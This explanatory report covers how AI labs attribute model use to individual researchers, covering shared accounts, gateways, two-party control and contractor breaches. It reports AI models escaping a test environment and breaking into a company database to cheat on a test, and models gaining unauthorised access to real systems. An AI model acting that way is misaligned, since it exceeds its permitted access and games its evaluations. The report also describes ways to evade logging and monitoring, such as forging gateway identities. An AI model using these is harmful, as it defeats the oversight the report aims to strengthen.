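# Individual accountability and access logging for frontier models in research labs

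## How a lab knows who used a model, and how sharing breaks the link

Individual attribution means tying a recorded action to one named person, with evidence that would stand up to a challenge. Banks and hospitals have long needed it for payments and patient files. Developers of frontier AI models (the most capable models of their time) need it because their staff and contractors work with models that the public cannot access, sometimes with the safety restrictions removed. Outside evaluators and scientific laboratories need it too when a developer gives them access to such a model.

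An investigation typically starts when a security reviewer finds something suspicious in the records, such as a request to an unreleased model for a working attack on a hospital's network, or a copy of a model file on a server where it doesn't belong. The record contains a time, a network address and an account name. The lab has to use these to identify the right person, since a dismissal or prosecution may follow. This is hard when several people share an account, a machine or a secret key. AI companies publish little about how they handle this, so most of the measured evidence on logins, locks and logs comes from hospitals, offices and scientific computing centres.

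### What people inside a lab can reach

AI developers generally use their strongest models themselves before anyone else does. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, call this internal deployment, meaning that a system is available only to the organisation that developed it. They give an economic reason to expect more of it: researchers are an AI company's scarcest labour, and a company whose model does part of their work may prefer to keep that model from competitors.

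According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), an early version of its model Claude Mythos Preview became available for internal use on 24 February 2026, and the company announced the model on 7 April. For those six weeks, employees had a system that could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic held a 24-hour review before opening the model to wide internal use, but the stated purpose was to check that the model would not damage internal infrastructure, not to check how employees would use it.

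The head start varies. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) put it at roughly six months for OpenAI's GPT-4, and note that outside testers had GPT-5 for three weeks before its release. Some models are never released. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that by August 2026 Anthropic had a stronger model, known only as Model 2, which it did not plan to release. SiliconANGLE says the model is heavily used inside the company.

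Inference access, one of several kinds of access to a frontier model, lets a person chat with the model or call it from a program. An insider (an employee, contractor or partner with authorised access who could misuse it) might ask for an exploit that no public model could write. The answer would be a page or two of text, which is easy to carry out of the building. Tools for everyday office work can also be useful to an insider. In October 2026, US agents arrested an OpenAI engineer over a recorder hidden in a conference room. A court filing alleges that the engineer had also used an AI tool for employees to look up documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) reported in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* that researchers took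 the case as a reason for tighter controls on employee access.

A helpful-only model is a version without the trained refusals of the public release. Labs keep such versions to measure what a model could do if misused. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview in a trial of how much the model helps people with virology protocols. An insider can get a dangerous answer from such a model without having to trick it. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes what models like this can do. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that versions of its GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails, together with a more capable pre-release model, had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools, in order to cheat on a test. A person with the same access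 could deliberately ask for something similar.

The same underlying model can therefore behave very differently depending on its settings. Anthropic later released one model in two configurations. Fable 5, for general use, has blocks on high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, has the relevant blocks lifted. A log that records the model but not the configuration leaves out much of what an investigator would want to know. Inside the labs, the blocks may be missing more often than outsiders assume. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes the research fellows Alan Chan and Sam Manning as saying that labs have often not deployed internal safeguards.

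Fine-tuning access lets a person train the model further on examples of their choosing. An insider could use it to remove the model's refusals and make a private helpful-only model. Delaney and colleagues also describe an insider with access to the training process who poisons synthetic training data or corrupts the evaluations that later models must pass. They warn that such changes could compound over time and be hard to detect. The relevant log entry may be months old by the time anyone notices.

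Access to the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, is the most serious kind, because whoever copies them has the model. RAND, a nonprofit US research organisation, pointed out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that a thief would then need little more than the model's architecture and some computing power, at an estimated cost of less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief's use would not pass through the developer's gateway, so it would not appear in the developer's records. The theft itself may also be missing from the log of prompts and answers. In an example from *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026), an insider with compromised credentials downloads the weights directly from the registry where the company stores its models. The traces are an unusually large download from the registry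 and a matching rise in outbound network traffic.

When something goes wrong, everyone with the relevant kind of access is a possible suspect, so attribution depends heavily on how many people have it. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers report approximate counts for each tier of access, including the number of people who can use helpful-only versions, and state whether they log all interactions. They also recommend sending this information to regulators in confidence, because a detailed account of insider controls could help an insider. Few such figures are public. One of the few descriptions of how widely access is shared comes from The Indian Express, whose sources said that anybody who could access OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many company projects. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to model weights.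 Some said the weights could not be secure unless the company cut the list to the low tens of people, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

### The chain from a person to an effect

Computer security distinguishes four terms that are easily confused. Identification means claiming to be a particular user, for example by typing a username. Authentication means checking that claim against a credential, which is anything that proves identity, such as a password, hardware key, token or badge. Authorization means deciding what that user may do. Accountability means being able to trace an action to the person who took it. When a whole team shares a login, the system still recognises the account, accepts the password and grants the right permissions, but accountability is lost, and nobody notices until there is an incident.

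Accountability depends on linking six elements: a person, a device, a session, a credential, a request and the request's effect. The person logs in on the device, which opens a session, the period during which the system accepts requests without asking for proof of identity again. Each request in the session carries a credential, often a temporary token. The evidence for the six elements is usually spread across different systems.

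| Element | In the example of a harmful request | Where the evidence usually sits |
|---|---|---|
| Person | The researcher at the keyboard | Staff directory, door records, witnesses |
| Device | A company laptop | Equipment register, device certificate |
| Session | A login at ten to nine | Log of the login service |
| Credential | The token or key sent with the request | Record of who received it and when |
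| Request | The prompt, or the command to read a file | Gateway or storage log |
| Effect | The exploit returned, or the file copied out | Stored output, network traffic log |

An investigator works backwards from an effect to the person who caused it. A matching time or request number links the effect to a request, and the key's identifier links the request to a credential. The credential is then traced to the session that obtained it, and the session to a device. The investigator makes all these links by comparing records from different machines. The final link, from the device to a person, has to be inferred, because software records a login but not who is physically using the device. A fingerprint reader or a hardware key makes the inference much stronger at the moment of login but adds little an hour later.

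Every join must be correct to identify the right person, so one weak join makes the whole chain unreliable. In an invented example where each of the five joins is right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the whole chain is right about 95 percent of the time. If one join is replaced with a login that eight people use equally often, the chance of naming the right person from the log alone falls to 0.99⁴ × 1/8, or about 12 percent. Making the other four joins perfect would raise it only to 12.5 percent.

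The chain can also break without any sharing, if nobody records the request. This happened at Anthropic on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which draws on the company's August 2026 risk report. A flag meant for internal use switched off both the filters against biological weapons and the logging of the affected traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had this access, and outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted them. The raw transcripts survived, but the flagged traffic never reached reviewers.

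### Five ways that sharing cuts the chain

When a team shares a login, the log no longer shows which member acted. An evaluation group might keep one account for a testing tool because the supplier charges for each user. The log still shows the account, the time, the network address and what the account did. The address may identify a single machine if members work from their own registered laptops, but not if they all connect through a common server. Each member can truthfully say that others had the password. The person responsible may not even be on the team list, since former members may remember the password and a colleague may have borrowed it once.

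An API key in a shared file makes it even harder to tell who used a model, because a program that uses a key may involve no personal login. An API key is a secret string that lets a program call a model, and anyone who has it can use it. The log shows an identifier for the key, the address the call came from, the model and the volume of traffic, but not who copied the key from the file. The user could be anyone who could read the file or who later received a copy. Removing the key from the file does not remove it from old versions of the code. Keys also leak publicly. RAND cites a search of a public library of Python software that found 57 working keys for Amazon's cloud.

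Anthropic's risk report describes a case of this sort. According to The Next Web, a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work. They had access for several weeks, including about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. The fast response is a good sign for containment but little evidence that Anthropic could identify the users, because a lab can cancel a key without knowing who has been using it.

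Several people can also end up using a login that a company issued to one named person. Fortune (2026) reported that a handful of users in a private Discord chat gained access to Mythos Preview on the day it was announced. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), they got in with the credentials of a member who worked for an outside contractor, and used the model regularly afterwards. Published accounts do not make clear whether this was the same event as the API-key incident. In a case like this, the account log would record several people's activity under one contractor's name, and an investigator might well not suspect that anyone else was involved.

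Shared accounts on a cluster make it hard to tell who read the model weights stored there. A cluster is a large set of machines with common storage, and research groups often run long training jobs on it under one account so that everyone can restart a job or open its files. The scheduler's log shows the account, job number, machine and time. The storage log, if the lab keeps one, shows which account's numeric ID read a given file. The login server may help, since common remote-login software can record which cryptographic key opened a connection, and group members may each have their own key. But when several people are working under the same ID, the logs don't show which of them read a file. Timing is of limited help, because a job may wait in a queue and copy a file hours after someone submitted it.

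An unlocked workstation is a worse case, because no entry in the log looks wrong. If a colleague uses a researcher's laptop while the researcher is at lunch, the log shows the right laptop, a valid session and a token properly issued to the researcher. It doesn't show who was typing. A team login leaves the investigator with a list of candidates, but here the investigator has a single, apparently well-supported name, and it is the wrong one.

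Lending a badge also breaks the link between a door record and a person. The door system records the badge number, door and time, but not who carried the badge. Investigators would naturally use door records to check whether an account's owner was at the keyboard, so a borrowed badge can corroborate a false story by placing the owner in a room that only the borrower entered. If someone holds the door for a colleague, the system doesn't record the colleague entering.

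Giving every researcher a separate identity solves most of these problems, but it is harder to do on shared research machines.

### Where RAND placed these controls

These weaknesses have been known for some time. RAND's 2024 study, which drew on interviews with 32 experts, set out five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should withstand. Level 1 should withstand amateurs, and level 2 should withstand professionals making opportunistic attempts. Level 3 covers cybercrime syndicates and insiders, level 4 covers the standard operations of leading state-backed groups, and level 5 covers the top-priority operations of the most capable nations. RAND judged that level 5 was not achievable at the time.

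RAND treated restrictions on sharing devices and accounts as basic precautions, placing them at level 1 along with access logs and enforced screen locks. Level 2 adds logging of all sensitive interactions, but its threat model excludes insiders, although RAND called them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Measures aimed at insiders begin only at level 3: software interfaces that let people use the weights without copying them, approval by more than one person for sensitive steps, automated anomaly detection, and a dedicated insider threat programme.

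As one of its level 3 measures, RAND recommended limiting the number of inferences made with the same credentials, to defend against people who collect a model's answers in order to imitate it. This limit depends on who holds which credential, because a researcher who can use four team keys as well as a personal one has five allowances.

The RAND levels are a useful guide to priorities, but they address the theft of weights and exclude the misuse of legitimate access to a model. A lab could meet a high level and still be unable to tell which researcher asked a helpful-only model for malware. The labs have not claimed to have solved the insider problem either. In its risk report of February 2026, quoted by Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic said that its security standard at the time could not defend against sophisticated insiders.

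### What a lab needs the name for

A lab may want attribution to deter misuse, detect it, investigate it, or clear people who had no part in it. A control can be good for one of these purposes and nearly useless for another, so it makes sense to judge it against each one separately.

However good a log is, it deters misuse only if people believe beforehand that their use is recorded. A researcher who knows that each request is linked to their identity may reconsider misusing the model. A notice about monitoring might deter some people even if the log is poor.

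A lab can often detect suspicious activity without knowing who is responsible. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* describes warning signs of this kind, such as a download far larger than routine use would explain. Shared accounts still make detection harder, though less obviously. Anomaly detection compares current behaviour with a normal pattern, and an account that ten people use for ten projects doesn't have a very clear one.

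Investigators need the whole chain of records to have survived. How long the lab keeps its logs and whether its systems' clocks agree can matter more to them than how quickly an alarm went off. Requiring a second person to approve a sensitive action also gives investigators a witness.

Clearing an innocent person probably takes the most evidence. An account name is enough to make someone a suspect, but to rule that person out, a lab needs good reason to think that someone else was using the account or that the activity was assigned work. A screen lock helps even if it never stops a thief, because it makes the name on a session more believable and gives a researcher whose screen was locked an answer to an accusation. Records of assigned work help too. The Next Web reports that when Anthropic went back over the contractor transcripts, an AI model flagged 1,197 of them as high risk for biological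 content. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Only 62 were left unexplained because staff could tell whose work each transcript belonged to. If everyone on the platform had used one key and left no other trace, all 1,197 would have needed explaining, and any of roughly 50,000 people might have written them.

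## Giving each researcher an identity of their own

Colleagues who share a login usually have a practical reason, and if a lab only forbids sharing, they will probably keep doing it in secret. The figures on how common sharing is come from offices, hospitals and a university, not from AI labs.

### Why people share accounts

*Normal and Easy* (Song, Faklaris and colleagues, 2019) reports two surveys of US workers from 2018. The first asked 98 people open questions about the accounts they shared with colleagues, and their answers were used to write a closed questionnaire for a sample of 288. Respondents to the questionnaire shared an average of 11.4 accounts at work, but this figure describes only people who share, since everyone in the sample shared at least one account. For the wider working population, the paper cites three larger surveys, in which 34 percent of 1,507 US adults said they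 shared passwords or accounts with co-workers, 23 percent of 1,167 respondents sometimes gave passwords to members of their work group, and 22 percent of 1,208 had shared an account with at least one colleague. It seems reasonable to guess that about a quarter of staff in an ordinary workplace share passwords or accounts.

The 288 respondents described 814 of their shared accounts in detail. Common reasons for sharing were having a central place for work and information (49 percent of these accounts), running an official company account (40 percent), seeing what colleagues were doing (36 percent), having fewer logins to manage (33 percent) and giving someone temporary or emergency access (24 percent). Only 18 percent were shared to save money. Many of the accounts were for social media or parcel delivery, where it makes sense for a company to have one identity, but 22 percent of respondents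 shared an internal work login, which is closer to a research lab's situation.

People who shared an account to see each other's work often found that they couldn't tell who had done what. A retail worker described wrong entries in a financial account that nobody could trace to a person. Shared passwords also tend to keep working after people who know them leave their jobs. When a colleague left, 42 percent of respondents changed the password, while 19 percent did nothing, sometimes because they trusted the person or thought any loss would be the company's problem.

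Some hospital staff borrow logins for the more basic reason that they have no account of their own. *Prevalence of Sharing Access Credentials in Electronic Medical Records*, by Hassidim, Korach and colleagues, reports an anonymous online survey of Israeli medical staff conducted in 2014. The researchers asked whether a colleague had ever given the respondent a login, because they expected people to admit receiving one more readily than giving one. Of 299 respondents, 220 (73.6 percent) said yes, including all 45 residents. Among interns, 83 percent gave as a reason that they needed the system for their duties but had no account, compared with 33 percent of everyone else. Interns also complained far more often that their permissions didn't cover their work. Nurses, whose duties are more narrowly defined, borrowed logins less.

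The 73.6 percent is almost certainly too high for medical staff in general. The survey reached about 2,500 people, and those who had borrowed a login may have been more likely to answer. If nobody who ignored the survey had ever borrowed one, the true share would be about 9 percent. In *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, an interview study in a hospital, most interviewees denied sharing logins, although five members of the support team said it happened. Those who explained why someone might do it mentioned a lack of time or of a free computer. People have reason to understate rule-breaking in an interview, so the denials are weak evidence too. The differences between groups in the Israeli survey are more useful than its overall figure, because they suggest something an employer can fix.

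*It's Problematic but I'm not Concerned* (Wang, Faklaris and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 23 students, faculty and other staff at a US research university, which is probably the closest setting to an AI lab. Seventeen shared accounts. Some did so to save grant money. Others had to cope with undergraduates who joined and left every few months, or with an account whose login codes went to an absent team member's phone. One student's group kept its passwords unencrypted in a group chat. Participants outside the IT department mostly thought the risk was low, and several assumed that IT would take care of security. Interviews with 23 people at one university are little evidence of how common any of this is, but the working conditions will be familiar to most people who have run a research group.

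People also share accounts for AI models. *Don't Look, But I Know You Do (2026)* draws on 36 interviews and a survey of 245 people in Korea, three-quarters of whom mainly used ChatGPT. The survey can't show how common sharing is, because it excluded people who didn't share and recruited the rest through personal contacts, social media and university forums.

A lab can remove some of the reasons people share accounts by giving newcomers an account on their first day, paying for enough seats, and setting up shared project folders that people open under their own names. If it tightens logins without doing any of this, people who lack access will keep borrowing other people's accounts.

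### One login for each person

Single sign-on uses one service to check the identity of everyone who logs in. A researcher logs in once in the morning, and the code store, the model gateway and the cluster all accept that service's signed statement of who they are. Each system records the same identifier for the same person, so investigators don't have to work out that "mlee", "lee_m" and "evaluser7" are all one person. When someone leaves, the lab closes one account, and the other systems stop accepting new logins from it. This is much more reliable than depending on a team to change a shared password.

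A hardware key, a small device holding a secret that never leaves it, makes the login difficult to steal. At login, the service sends a new random challenge, the person touches the key, and the key signs the challenge together with the website's address. A fake login page can pass a stolen password or six-digit code on to the real site, but the real site rejects a signature made on the fake page because it contains the wrong address.

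A hardware key also makes sharing an account less convenient. About 13 percent of the shared accounts in the survey by Song and colleagues had a second login step, and people got around it by waiting for the colleague with the phone to pass on the code. Nobody can read out the secret in a hardware key, so people have to hand over the key itself. Hassidim and colleagues warned that medical staff would still leave physical tokens for each other, just as they had passed on passwords, and that fingerprint checks might lead some of them to return to paper forms.

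They proposed instead that each user of the medical record be able to take one action with full privileges. Using this option would alert a senior physician or security officer. A junior doctor could then deal with an emergency under their own name. A lab could do the same for a researcher who needs a restricted evaluation set late at night. The system would grant one use, record who took it, and notify a manager, who would review it the next morning. The researcher would not need to wake a colleague for a password.

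Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists single sign-on, hardware keys and role-based permissions among the measures that protect its model weights. It describes each in only a few words, so an outsider can conclude that Anthropic had these standard measures in place in May 2025, but not how many of its systems they covered. Coverage was presumably incomplete, since the remaining work included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses".

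### Personal keys and the gateway

Single sign-on works well when a person logs in through a browser, but much research use of models comes from programs, which usually need an API key. The simplest improvement on a shared team key is to give each researcher a separate one. The lab can then cancel one key without stopping anyone else's work, and unusual activity is easier to spot against one person's normal use. Short-lived keys are better still, because someone who finds a key in an old file next month can do little with it if it expired within a day. The researcher's program has to get each new key from the login service, which also ties the key to a recent login.

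Model providers supply some of the tools a lab needs to identify each researcher. OpenAI and Anthropic let a customer divide its account into projects or workspaces, each with its own keys. OpenAI also distinguishes a person's keys from those of a service account, which is an account for a program. Both companies accept a field in each request that identifies the end user. They ask customers to fill it with a code rather than a name or email address, so that the provider can report abuse by one user without learning who that user is. The field is useful only if the lab controls what goes into it, because anyone with a team key could otherwise enter a colleague's code.

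A gateway gives the lab that control. It is a server between researchers and a model that checks who each user is, forwards the request and records it. Researchers never see the provider's key. Suppose that a researcher named Lee runs a script that asks a model to analyse a piece of malware:

1. Lee logs in through single sign-on with a hardware key, and the gateway issues a personal key that expires that evening.
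2. The script sends the request to the gateway with Lee's key.
3. The gateway looks up the key, finds Lee, and checks whether Lee's project allows this model in this configuration.
4. It removes Lee's key, attaches the provider's key and a code that stands for Lee, and forwards the request.
5. It writes a line in its log, together with the number that the provider gave the request, and returns the answer.

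If Lee had used a team key instead, the only record might be the provider's. The two invented lines below show the record each route produces.

```
Team key:
2026-11-12 14:03:22  key=eval-team  address=198.51.100.7
  model=M  tokens=1840  result=ok

Gateway:
2026-11-12 14:03:22  user=mlee  key=mlee-1112  login=7f3a
  device=laptop-2291  project=malware-evals
  model=M  config=helpful-only  tokens=1840
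  provider_request=81f6  result=ok
```

The address in the team-key line belongs to the cluster's internet connection, which everybody on the cluster shares. An investigator starting from that line has only a time, a team, and the members' memories. The gateway line can be traced to a login, and from there to a hardware key and a laptop. The gateway line also records the project, which helps Lee if the request was assigned work. In the earlier example, sharing a login among eight people cut the chance of naming the right person from 95 percent to 12 percent. A gateway recovers most of that loss if people don't share their personal keys.

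A researcher might paste their personal key into a colleague's script to save time, and the log would then attribute the colleague's requests to that researcher. The gateway can make sharing less tempting by issuing personal keys quickly, and it can tie each key to a registered device so that a copy fails elsewhere. Programs that run overnight each need a service account with a named owner, or researchers will run them with their own keys. The same problem is harder to solve when an AI agent works with a researcher's key.

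For a company that develops its own models, the gateway sits in front of the internal service that runs them. It is useful only if researchers can't run the models some other way, because anyone with something to hide could then bypass it. Network rules therefore have to block any call to the service that doesn't come through the gateway, and the lab has to restrict who can load the weights onto a spare machine and run the model there.

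US national laboratories already give staff access to several companies' models through a single gateway, such as Argo at Argonne National Laboratory and CBORG at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. CBORG issues API keys to individual members of staff, while Argo has relied on a laboratory username that the user's program sends with each request. A program can send any name its author types, so a username is weak evidence of who made the request unless the gateway also checks it against a login. Both laboratories had ordinary reasons to build a gateway, such as managing costs and keeping data under their own agreements with suppliers. A lab may therefore get much of this attribution from a system it wants anyway.

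### Accounts that have to stay shared

Some accounts have to be shared, because a piece of laboratory equipment may have only one administrator login or a supplier may sell only a single account. For shared accounts and credentials, control IA-2(5) in Special Publication 800-53, the security control catalogue of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires organisations to authenticate each user individually before granting access to the shared account or resource. NIST includes this control in its baseline for high-impact systems, where a breach could do severe damage, and leaves it optional for lower-impact systems.

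Individual authentication doesn't achieve much unless it is linked to what the researcher does next. If three researchers log in to their laptops with their own credentials at nine and one of them types a shared password at eleven, the shared account's log won't show which of them used it. The lab needs a system that checks the person's identity and then opens the shared session itself, so that a single record contains both the identity and the session.

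In account checkout, a password vault holds the credentials of the shared account. A researcher logs in to the vault under their own name, requests the account and gets sole use of it for a fixed period. Ideally the vault enters the password without displaying it. When the period ends, the vault closes the session and changes the password. If a file disappears at 10:25 and the vault lent the account to one person from 10:00 to 10:40, the investigator has a strong lead. Without the password change, everyone who had ever borrowed the account and seen the password would also be a suspect.

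Wang and colleagues found a tool of this type in use at the university, where one IT group kept its shared credentials in an electronic vault. The vault was linked to the university's own accounts, and only people with permission could open it. One of the students described a homemade alternative, a shared online calendar in which group members entered the times when they planned to use an account. The calendar prevents clashes and might help an investigator a little, but it records only planned use, and someone misusing the account is unlikely to enter that in the calendar.

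Checkout suits accounts that people need rarely and briefly, such as the administrator login of a storage system. It works poorly for everyday research. If eight people need an account at the same time, seven have to wait, and they'll soon find a way to bypass the vault.

On a cluster, it is usually better to remove the shared account. Group permissions on a folder let people open each other's files without a common login, and schedulers can let named people manage a team's jobs. Where a shared account has to remain, researchers can log in as themselves and then switch to it. The audit system in Linux, the operating system on most clusters, keeps the user ID from the original login even after the switch, so a file access record can identify both the shared account and the person using it. A job that the scheduler starts hours later doesn't automatically inherit that ID, so the scheduler needs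 to keep its own record of who submitted the job.

Scientific computing had a larger version of this problem in the 2000s. TeraGrid, a network of US supercomputing centres, wanted to serve scientists who would never learn to use a supercomputer directly. Research communities built websites, called science gateways, where a biologist could fill in a form and have a supercomputer run the calculation. Opening an account for each visitor at every centre was impractical, so the website submitted all the jobs under one community account. Several thousand people could therefore appear to a centre as a single user. If one of them ran something harmful, the centre could only block the whole community or do nothing.

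Welch, Barlow and colleagues (2007), in *A AAAA Model to Support Science Gateways with Community Accounts*, proposed a security model for these accounts that covered authentication, authorization, auditing and accounting. Under such an arrangement, the centre trusts the website to check its own users, but the website has to be able to identify who was behind each job. TeraGrid later had gateways attach a signed statement about the user to each job's temporary certificate, which put the user's identifier in the centre's own records. The centre could then refuse one user without cutting off the others.

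A gateway to an AI model is in much the same position as those websites. The provider sees one customer, and the code in the user field takes the place of the signed statement. In both cases the provider or the centre depends on the organisation in the middle to check its users properly and report them honestly. A signature proves that the statement came from the gateway unaltered, but not that the gateway identified the right person.

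### Two people for the weights

A gateway controls requests to a model. For the weights, some developers go further and require two-party authorization, which means a second person must approve a sensitive action. In the version Anthropic described in May 2025, an employee who needs access to model weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically after a limited period.

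Requiring two people instead of one helps against an outside attacker, who then has to take over both accounts. If an attacker had a 1 in 100 chance of taking over any given account, and the chances were independent, the chance of taking over both would be 1 in 10,000. They won't be independent, since colleagues use the same software and may fall for the same trick, so the true figure is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100.

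The gain for attribution is at least as large. Suppose 40 people may ask for access to the weights. If access is permanent, all 40 are suspects when a copy turns up somewhere it shouldn't be. If permissions are temporary, perhaps two people held one when the copy was made. Investigators can check the reason each of them gave and ask their approvers what the requests were supposed to be for. The other 38 have a good defense against any accusation, as long as the lab has closed other routes to the weights.

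The weak point of two-party authorization is the approver. Someone who gets 30 requests a day from trusted colleagues is likely to approve them without much thought. Even a careful approver sees only the stated reason, not what the requester does afterwards. Two people can also conspire, though an insider then has to find an accomplice and risk being reported.

The Anthropic security standard that included two-party control covered "basic" insiders, whom the company defined as people with neither permanent nor temporary access to systems that process model weights. It classed anyone who had such access, or could request it, as a sophisticated insider and put that risk outside the standard. Anthropic therefore did not claim that the standard would stop the employees who use two-party control, though the control may still deter them and would certainly help to identify them.

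Few labs could apply the rule to ordinary prompts, because researchers may send thousands in a day. It could reasonably cover rarer steps, such as opening a helpful-only model to a new project or turning off a gateway's logging. For example, a second reviewer at Anthropic might have asked why the internal flag that switched off filters and logging applied to contractors.

### The gateway as a target

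All of these designs rely heavily on the security of a few machines. A gateway holds the provider's keys, records which personal key belongs to whom, and may also store the prompts. An attacker who takes it over could copy the provider's key and call the model directly, without the requests appearing in the gateway's log. Worse, the attacker could issue a personal key in an innocent researcher's name and make requests that would be convincingly logged as that researcher's.

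In March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that lets an organisation reach many model providers through one server and issue separate keys to its users. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, a group known as TeamPCP carried out the attack, and another group, Lapsus$, used the compromise to get into Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. The attackers allegedly took about four terabytes of data, including personal information about job candidates. Mercor also handled data for model developers, and Meta paused its contracts with the company.

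Information from the Mercor breach reportedly helped a group work out where Anthropic hosted Mythos Preview, which the group later accessed without authorisation. The group also relied on the access of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor, and none of the accounts reports that a key stolen from LiteLLM opened the model. The evidence that each breach caused the next is therefore thinner than the Tom's Hardware article suggests. The Mercor breach does show that a popular gateway program is worth attacking, and that the organisations using it can suffer through no fault in their own code.

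A lab can limit the damage while keeping the gateway. It can ask the provider to accept its key only from the gateway's network address, so that a stolen copy won't work elsewhere. It can send the gateway's log to a separate machine that the gateway's administrators don't control. It can also compare the provider's request count with the gateway's. If the provider counted 10,400 requests on the lab's account last week and the gateway recorded 10,000, then 400 bypassed the gateway, and someone should find out how. This comparison takes little effort and would catch honest mistakes as well as theft.

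A team key has many of the same weaknesses, because copies of it sit in scripts and on laptops that nobody monitors. One well-guarded server is probably safer, but a lab that installs a gateway and then neglects it could end up worse off than before, because people will trust the names in its log even if they are wrong.

### Contractors outside the scheme

Even the best identity system inside a company doesn't cover people who reach its models from outside. The private Discord group described earlier used Mythos Preview this way, through a member who worked for a contractor. Anthropic had restricted the model to selected organisations. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) puts the number at 12 named launch partners, including Anthropic, and around 40 others. Bloomberg reported the unauthorised access on 21 April 2026, after group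 members provided screenshots and a live demonstration.

Anthropic said the next day that it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor's environment, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. It had found no sign that the access extended beyond that environment or affected its own systems. In The Next Web's analysis, the group exploited the gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and the controls at a vendor that had been given access.

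The group reportedly kept to harmless tasks, such as building websites, so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. If so, monitoring for dangerous prompts would have found nothing, but monitoring who was using each account might have exposed the group. Wang and colleagues describe a university IT department that noticed logins to about 20 students' accounts from the same network address. The students' parents had given the passwords to a financial-aid consultant. In the contractor's case, a single account would have been active in several places, perhaps at the same time. Requiring a hardware key and a registered laptop to log in might have kept the other members out, although the contractor could still have typed in prompts for them. The published reports don't say which of these measures the vendor had.

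The number of authorised users makes such cases hard to avoid. In *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, says that thousands of people across the partner companies probably had access and that a leak "was bound to happen". His figure is an outside estimate, but if even 2,000 people had access and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting someone else in, the chance of at least one leak would be about 86 percent. A developer with that many users can't count on preventing every leak, so it becomes more valuable to be able to tell quickly whose access has leaked.

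This may be the incident described in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, in which contractors obtained an API key and could access Mythos Preview for about two weeks. The dates fit, since Bloomberg's story appeared exactly two weeks after the model's announcement, but the coverage of the report doesn't link the two.

Anthropic said in May 2025 that third-party partners had to have security controls equivalent to its own, including multi-factor authentication, role-based access, audit logging and protection against insiders. The document lists this requirement under "Third-party environments", but the entry doesn't specify whether these include companies whose staff rate and test models. The Next Web reports that Anthropic wrote in the risk report that its previous report, in February, had not considered its human feedback platforms as a source of risk.

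A login system cannot make up for poor vetting of the people who are given accounts. According to the report, Anthropic judged that, before April 2026, a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, for instance as a red-teamer, and many vendors did not screen applicants well enough to stop even relatively unskilled attackers. Giving each contractor a separate key would then have recorded the activity of someone nobody had properly checked, possibly under a false name. Individual attribution therefore depends on the employer confirming who a new worker is, and if a vendor does that badly, the mistake carries over into the developer's logs.

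Outside evaluators need similar care, because they often work with models that have fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models, being tested without cybersecurity safeguards, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models had reached the internet through a misconfiguration in a third party's evaluation environment. The developer was again relying on settings that somebody else controlled, although in this case no person had misused a login.

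A developer can close much of the gap by giving each contractor a named account on its own gateway, rather than giving the vendor one key. Each account comes with a hardware key and access only to the models that the work requires. The developer then keeps the log and can cut off one person without stopping the project, but it still depends on the vendor to verify identities and to report promptly when somebody leaves. Scientific laboratories given a restricted model may resist, since their prompts can reveal unpublished research. The community-account arrangement is a workable compromise for them. The laboratory runs the gateway and keeps the names, the developer receives a stable code for each user, and a contract obliges the laboratory to match a code to a person when the developer reports misuse.

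## When an AI agent acts under a researcher's name

Even if every researcher has a personal key and every request goes through a gateway, the log can name someone who did not enter, review or intend the action. Researchers now hand much of their work to AI agents, programs in which a model chooses steps and carries them out by running commands, editing files and calling other services. An agent needs permissions to do this, and it often gets them by delegation, meaning that a person lets it use some or all of their own. The log then shows whose permissions the agent used, but not necessarily who acted.

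### How much of the work agents do

The clearest published figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its codebase as of May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90 percent or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code. OpenAI's disclosure is harder to interpret. Transformer reported in July 2026 that OpenAI had increased the proportion of its computing power devoted to writing internal AI code a hundredfold in six months. Without a starting level, we can infer little about how much of the code is AI-written.

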